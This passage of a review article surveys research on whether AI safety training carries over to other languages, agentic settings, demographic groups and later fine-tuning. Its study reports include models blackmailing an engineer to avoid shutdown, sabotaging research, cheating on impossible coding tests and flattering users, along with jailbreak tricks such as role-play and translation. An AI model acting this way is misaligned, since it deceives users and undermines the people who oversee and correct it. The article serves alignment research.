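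The commercial models clearly lost good behaviour but kept the skill of using the tool. They opened about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the share they opened for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. However, opening a page is very easy. On a harder test, summarising the goal of the same harmful requests, the commercial and larger open models succeeded for between 60.1% and 94.7% of requests in the four less-used languages. The models may therefore have failed to refuse some requests because they understood them poorly.

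Poor understanding cannot easily explain why the commercial models gave more harmful answers, because a model needs some skill to help usefully with a harmful request. The increase also remained when Nawal and colleagues looked only at requests whose pages the same model had opened in English. Among these, the share of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to at least 66.0% in every other language.

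The small models seemed safer after opening the page, but mostly because they had become less capable. They could summarise the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the less-used languages. An automated check classified 70.1% of their harmless answers in English as real refusals. The share was lowest in Lao, at 23.3%. Most of the other harmless answers were useless or showed that the model had misunderstood the request. When Nawal and colleagues excluded requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they found no drop in harm among the requests that the models understood.

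Gemma-4-31B was almost as likely to open harmful pages in English as in most of the other languages tested. It opened 34.1% of them in English and between 35.4% and 36.3% in Hindi, Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. However, 77.2% of its English answers after opening a page were already harmful, so it had little good behaviour at that stage to lose in other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human judgements, found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against prompts designed to get around safety training and strongest against copyright violations. The size of the loss therefore depends on both the language and the type of harm.

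### Why does refusal weaken in other languages?

Aziz and colleagues looked inside their models to find out whether they still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in rare languages. They averaged the models' activations for each kind of request in the common languages, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for harmfulness. The score of a new request x is

$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v,$$

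where h(x) is the model's activations for the request and v is the direction. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which is evidence that refusals depend on it.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most rare languages, even where the models seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower than in common languages. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5, and harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 2 in English and 0 in Yoruba. The scores separate the two kinds in both languages, but the model answers most of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

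This resembles the failure of a threshold that developers fitted to source data. Aziz and colleagues tested a repair that sets a new threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the new language. Without changing the model's weights, the repair then adds the direction to the activations for requests classified as harmful and removes it for the others. The refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

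A misplaced threshold is only part of the explanation. The repair correctly classified about two-thirds of the harmful requests that the Qwen model still answered, but adding the direction was not enough to make the model refuse them.

### Agents and very long inputs

A model may also behave well in conversation but not when it can take actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models as agents in regulated fields and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in words while attempting the forbidden action with a tool. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the six models did this 219 times in total. The wording of the instructions changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. These results show that a refusal in text is weak evidence of safe action. They do not compare safety with the models' success on harmless versions of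 the same tasks.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did make that comparison, testing whether input length alone affects an agent's skill and its refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks in which agents work with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant random text after each one.

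The models' skill often fell sharply. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%, while its refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. The extra refusals may not reflect better judgement, because a confused model can also decline to continue. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero. Its refusals of harmful tasks fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half their original rate according to its main text. But it became almost unable to complete the harmful tasks, so fewer refusals did not lead to more harm.

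Other models were steadier. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about 10 points on harmless tasks, and its refusals dipped slightly, then rose sharply near its maximum input length. GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate throughout, so its good behaviour carried over. Its skill was also stable, but the researchers tested that only up to 10,000 tokens of added text.

This experiment provides little evidence that good behaviour fails first. Random text is a poor substitute for a long conversation, in which a user may gradually persuade a model to cooperate. Skill fell more slowly when the added text came before the task, as earlier conversation would, so the results for text after the task may exaggerate how much skill models lose in normal use.

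### Are all groups equally protected?

How well a model resists producing hostile content can depend on whom the content targets. *The Selective Safety Trap*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports tests with 44,000 English and Portuguese prompts meant to make models produce hateful text about 16 demographic groups. The share of prompts that a model resisted varied by up to 33% between groups, and the difference grew with model size.

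*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), the later and fuller version, covers 14 models and reports differences between groups of up to 42%. On average, models protected Black people best and people with disabilities least well. The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, but the differences were smaller. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on groups that are prominent in American public debate, leaving models unfamiliar with attacks on other groups. This is plausible, but they did not examine the models' training data.

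Differences in protection between groups grow with model size partly because the smallest model resists so few attempts. The smallest Qwen model resisted only 2% of the attempts, so all groups were almost equally unprotected, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between them. A model almost 20 times as large resisted 16%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Its rate was 31% for attacks on Black people and 7% to 8% for attacks on people with mental or physical disabilities. Even the least protected groups were better protected than in the smallest model. Still, the standard deviation roughly doubled relative to the average rate, from 20% to 39%, so the low starting point does not explain the whole increase.

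Across model families, larger models are not always more resistant. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters resisted 36% of the attempts, more than twice as many as the largest Qwen model, with a slightly smaller spread between groups. Brito and colleagues then trained this Llama model on examples of good refusals that excluded attacks on Native Americans. Its resistance to attacks on that group still rose from 32% to 73%. Protection can therefore carry over to a group absent from the added training, which weakens their suggestion that models merely memorise which groups to protect.

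The study did not measure skill on the same inputs. It also had no harmless prompts about the same groups, so a model that refused to discuss a group at all would count as protecting it. The prompts for different groups were developed from different hateful statements, so some attacks may have been easier to recognise than others.

### Does fairness training for gender carry over?

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested whether fairness training on one attribute carries over to others. They used DPO to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about gender stereotypes. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on nine attributes that this training did not cover, including age, religion and physical appearance.

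The benchmark they used, BBQ, comes close to measuring fairness and skill on the same inputs. It has two versions of each scenario. In one, a man and a woman apply for a job and the text doesn't show who is better qualified, so the right answer to "Who is better qualified?" is "unknown". Naming either person suggests that the model is relying on a stereotype. In the other version, the text contains the answer, and the model only has to find it. The table compares accuracy before and after the gender training.

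| Model | Gender, answer unknown | Appearance, answer unknown | Appearance, answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6% → 99.4% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 89.4% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% → 100% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

On questions about physical appearance, all three models got better at finding an answer in the text but worse at responding that the answer was unknown when the text did not give one. Overall accuracy, averaged across the two versions of the questions, rose by 3 to 6 points, which hid the decline.

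One possible explanation is that the training made the models more willing to name a person. The right answer was a person in about half of the training questions, and before training the models often answered "unknown" even when the text made the answer clear. But a general increase in willingness cannot be the whole explanation, since accuracy on gender questions with no clear answer stayed high or improved.

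The decline was not typical of the other attributes. Across the three models and nine attributes, accuracy on questions with an unknown answer rose in 19 of 27 cases, though some of the changes were small enough to be chance. Llama's accuracy on these questions, for example, rose by 11.6 points for race and 19.8 points for gender. Accuracy on questions with the answer in the text rose in all 27 cases. Fairness training therefore usually carried over at least partly, but a developer who tested only gender, or only averages, would have missed the cases where it did harm.

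## Which training makes good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Good behaviour has carried over furthest when developers rewarded it in realistic conversations, or trained a model on carefully reasoned answers to ethical questions. It carried over less well when they trained a model on the right actions in situations like the test, or trained it on stories about well-behaved AIs and gave it no safety training afterwards. Few experiments change only one feature of the training, so it is hard to say which matters most. Later training can weaken good behaviour, sometimes while the model's skills improve.

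### How a narrow lesson can spread

Language models sometimes learn far more from a narrow set of examples than their developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests that idea.

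They build on the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its early training text. Later examples then make it act more like the characters who would have produced them. In a simplified version with two characters, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}\;\prod_i\frac{P(\text{example}_i\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}_i\mid\text{careful})}.$$

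Suppose the odds of the malicious character over the careful one start at 1 to 999. The malicious character would write insecure code half the time and the careful one 5% of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 10. After three examples the odds are about even, and the model may also act maliciously outside programming. Real training does not follow this formula exactly, but there is some evidence for the idea. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening them increased misbehaviour on many tasks.

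*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (ICLR 2026) reports that training can also change which learned behaviours a model expresses without changing the behaviours themselves.

If a shared character drives a model's behaviour, its scores on different alignment tests should be correlated. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across a range of OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, though this was higher than expected by chance. The strongest common pattern explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. The scores are therefore weakly related, and a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another.

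### Rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations

To train good behaviour directly, Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write conversations that combined fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots, which requires new software. A good answer limits any change to a few robots, rather than updating all of them for the sake of appearance, and says plainly what risk remains.

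The researchers then gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with these conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. On new conversations of the same kind, this model scored 60.7 out of 100, compared with 40.6 for the other. It also did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not designed for this training, and scored an average of 9.1 points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

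Some of these tests covered the same fields as the training, so the researchers trained another model and rewarded good behaviour only in health conversations. It did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results. A model can pass the checks on the impossible coding problems only by cheating.

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary training | Good behaviour rewarded in health only |
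|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding problems | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning without deception | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions that probe alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The gain on coding was large, but a score of 40 still means a lot of cheating. In the opposite test, a model whose special training excluded health and science also improved on health and mental health questions.

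In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the rewards mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the desired traits significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

Some of the gain came with more refusals. The model trained in all twelve fields refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But refusals do not explain the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused. Its score also rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on software engineering tasks.

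The benefit seems to shrink with distance from the training data. It was 20.1 points on new conversations of the same kind, 9.1 on the independent tests, and 3.6 on the 16 of those tests with data from real ChatGPT use. These figures do not give the share of the benefit that carried over, because the tests have different scales and the ordinary model may have had less room to improve on some of them. The margins of error also describe variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained by the same procedure can behave quite differently on new data.

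### Right actions, reasons and advice

In invented dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did something seriously wrong to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prevent this in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the share of cases in which the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

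| Added training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, best version | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of similar dilemmas helped surprisingly little on its own, even though the AI did the right thing in every example. The examples that helped more came from a model that had been given extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules. The researchers removed these instructions before training. These answers discussed the ethical problem more often, while many of the original answers ignored the chance to misbehave. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in every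 dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

The character explanation fits this result. An AI that just does its job might have good values, or it might not have noticed the opportunity for blackmail. An answer that explains why blackmail would be wrong is much stronger evidence of good values, so training on it should move the model further towards a character that has them. But the extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

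In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI what to do. The AI takes no action, so these conversations differ much more from the tests than the similar dilemmas do. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice, not only on its difference from the tests. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, only slightly less often than with no added training.

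Training on similar dilemmas also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall of the versions compared in these audits. Anthropic had also trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Such training can therefore improve a model's results on the test that revealed a problem without removing much of the problem. Similarly, adjusting a classifier's cut-offs can close a fairness gap at one hospital but not at the next.

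Targeted training sometimes has a broader effect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety tests at once while preserving general skill. Their best methods also worked on a test kept out of the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests may have helped, since a method then has to do more than fit the peculiarities of one. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and carrying over to new tests of a known failure is easier than preventing unknown failures.

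### Stories and documents about well-behaved AIs

Language models are trained on many texts about dangerous AIs, both fiction and AI safety research, and may imitate the AIs described. Developers could counter this by adding documents about AIs that behave well to midtraining, the stage between the initial training on text and the later training on tasks. Tice and colleagues found that models trained on such documents chose the better action in about 75% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about AIs that behave badly.

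OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether this effect lasts in a larger and more realistic setting. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, and ended up with similar skills.

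On the multiple-choice questions, which closely resembled the documents, the versions ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. These differences faded in more realistic tests, where good examples had no clear advantage over bad ones. In conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly, and both did as well as or better than the version with no added documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as the impossible coding problems, all three versions had similar average scores. OpenAI hypothesises that both kinds of document may have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which helped it learn from later training.

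Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. They trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and then on a general set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories described difficult everyday conversations and what the AI thought as it handled them. In another experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless answers.

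The two studies conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI did find a difference on two conversation tests, including blackmail, where the version trained on good examples behaved best. So part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. The documents also differed. OpenAI's mostly described an AI choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's explained a whole set of values and gave them to a named character.

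Later safety training may matter too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a written description of the behaviour their developers want, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which description the documents had discussed. Documents may therefore work partly by changing what a model learns from later examples. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its models had few such examples to learn from.

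### Does good behaviour survive further training?

Developers and users often train a finished model further. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the effect of harmful further training by teaching two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each model lost.

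| Test | No reinforcement learning | Good behaviour rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 35 | 31 |
| Health questions from professionals | 30 | 21 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions that probe alignment | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 27 | 16 |

The harmful training made both models much worse at health questions, as intended. But the model that had earlier been rewarded for good behaviour kept far more of that behaviour on other subjects. The other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from long reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewards for good behaviour.

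A test with a harmful instruction gave a fairer comparison, because both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. When a prompt told them to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average health score fell from 39.5 to 14.4, while the trained model's fell from 45.5 to about 33.6. Telling them to be careful advisers raised both scores by about nine points, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

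Even training data with no bad answers can damage good behaviour. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model always agreed. The training improved the model's arithmetic, including on a related kind of problem that was not in the data. But the model also began to agree with wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine.

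The researchers counted a wrong agreement only if the model gave the correct answer when asked directly, so the model was not agreeing out of ignorance. This is one of the clearest cases of a model gaining skill while losing honesty. The model became less honest because the data rewarded agreement in every case, not because of narrow training alone. A skin cancer classifier was rewarded for using the wrong feature in much the same way, when it learned from doctors' ink marks.

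Azarbal and colleagues then compared seven ways to keep the skill without the flattery. All of them used a small set of good examples, less than a quarter the size of the main training data. The simplest way is to mix these examples into the training. Another is to penalise the model for drifting away from its original answers to the same prompts. If θ is the new model's parameters, the loss becomes

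$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where π gives a model's probability for each possible answer to a prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. For example, suppose the original model corrects a user's mistake with a probability of 90% and agrees with a probability of 10%. If the new model's probabilities are 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

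The model learned the good examples mixed into its training but still misbehaved elsewhere, and giving those examples enough weight to prevent this reduced its skill. The KL penalty did better than the more elaborate methods, but there was still a trade-off between skill and good behaviour. The results for flattery had wide margins of error. Results were steadier in a second experiment, which used about 300 good examples on other subjects to try to confine a larger model's bad advice to medical questions.

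How widely the good examples improved behaviour depended on their subject. Only corrections of wrong answers about common divisors prevented flattery on that subject; corrections about capital cities did not. To study this more closely, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and the model's accuracy on all other kinds of word fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word of another kind to the training restored little accuracy beyond that word, but adding five words of that kind also improved accuracy on kinds still missing from the training.

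### Does the method of fine-tuning matter?

Some methods of further training may damage safety less than others. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless material, including school mathematics, and then tried to make it answer harmful requests. They used five known tricks, such as asking it to play a role or translating the request into Zulu.

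One study compared six methods: plain imitation, DPO, ORPO, a KL penalty, labels that mark whether an answer should be safe, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts openly ask for a bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the request. Under the character explanation, this could work because a careful but obedient character might also give a bad answer when asked for one.

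Vennemeyer and colleagues found that after a little training, models were similarly vulnerable to attack whichever method was used. With more training, attacks succeeded increasingly often on models trained with plain imitation or DPO, and least often on those trained with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model gave in to 8.7% of attacks and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the model resisted attacks nearly as well, giving in to 9.3%, and solved 73.5% of the problems.

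The results averaged over all amounts of training are less clear. For mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after plain imitation, 6.8% after ORPO and 11.5% after training with the KL penalty, the worst result of the six methods. This conflicts with the study's general conclusion that a KL penalty substantially limits the damage. For engineering, law and computer security, the differences between methods were within the margin of error. Support for the penalty is stronger on a questionnaire about traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. With a lot of training, models agreed with statements expressing these traits more often after plain imitation, DPO or inoculation prompting, but not significantly more often after ORPO or the KL penalty.

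The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the training data. The training for ORPO and DPO included unsafe answers as examples to avoid, which gave those models information about safety that plain imitation lacked. No method has been consistently best for keeping good behaviour. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, where the training aimed at safety itself, DPO protected against new harmful prompts much better than ORPO did.

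### Breadth, reasons or stage of training?

Rewards in health conversations alone improved behaviour in programming, so a wide range of subjects does not seem essential. Varying the form of the training can still help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and more varied background instructions to conversations containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, but behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training, a small but significant effect. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas involved using tools.

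Results for classical models are similarly mixed. Pretraining on broad collections of images improved calibration on new data, and attack resistance held up fairly well in several tests where the training images included different styles. But adding Australian skin images to the US data did not reduce the age gap in Colombia. More varied training data may help mainly when they include the kind of change the model will later face.

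What training rewards also matters in both kinds of model. Training on the conversations designed by Jagadeesh and colleagues did not improve alignment when it rewarded general helpfulness. Similarly, classifiers trained on tissue images for accuracy alone had almost no resistance to attacks on images from a new hospital, unlike classifiers given adversarial training.

In Anthropic's experiments, training on the best examples with reasoning left much less misbehaviour than training on examples of right actions alone. Reasoning may not be necessary, because OpenAI's rewards also had a wide effect, though many of its criteria were about explaining risks or uncertainty. Classifiers cannot learn from explanations in this way. The nearest equivalent is choosing models by their internal features, which also uses more information than whether the outputs are right.

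The evidence about the stage of training is the weakest. The studies of documents, examples and rewards differ in both content and timing, and none tests the same material at more than one stage. Kutasov and colleagues did turn some documents into conversations with the same content. The documents taught the model the facts of the constitution better, but the gap was smaller when the model answered open questions about its values.

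It is also unclear how new these test situations are. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most tests of language models to showing an image classifier a familiar type of fork from a familiar angle. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, would be much harder. The essay likens the step from a chatbot to an AI that helps run the world to the harder case. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may depend on some of the same traits as the training, such as honesty, even though the subjects and formats differ. They see this as part of their hypothesis, since a few broad traits would be easier to train than every behaviour separately.

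In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement, made seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is compatible with that paper's results, because a method can work well in selected tests while most training still has a narrow effect. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found signs of narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in an invented dilemma had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.
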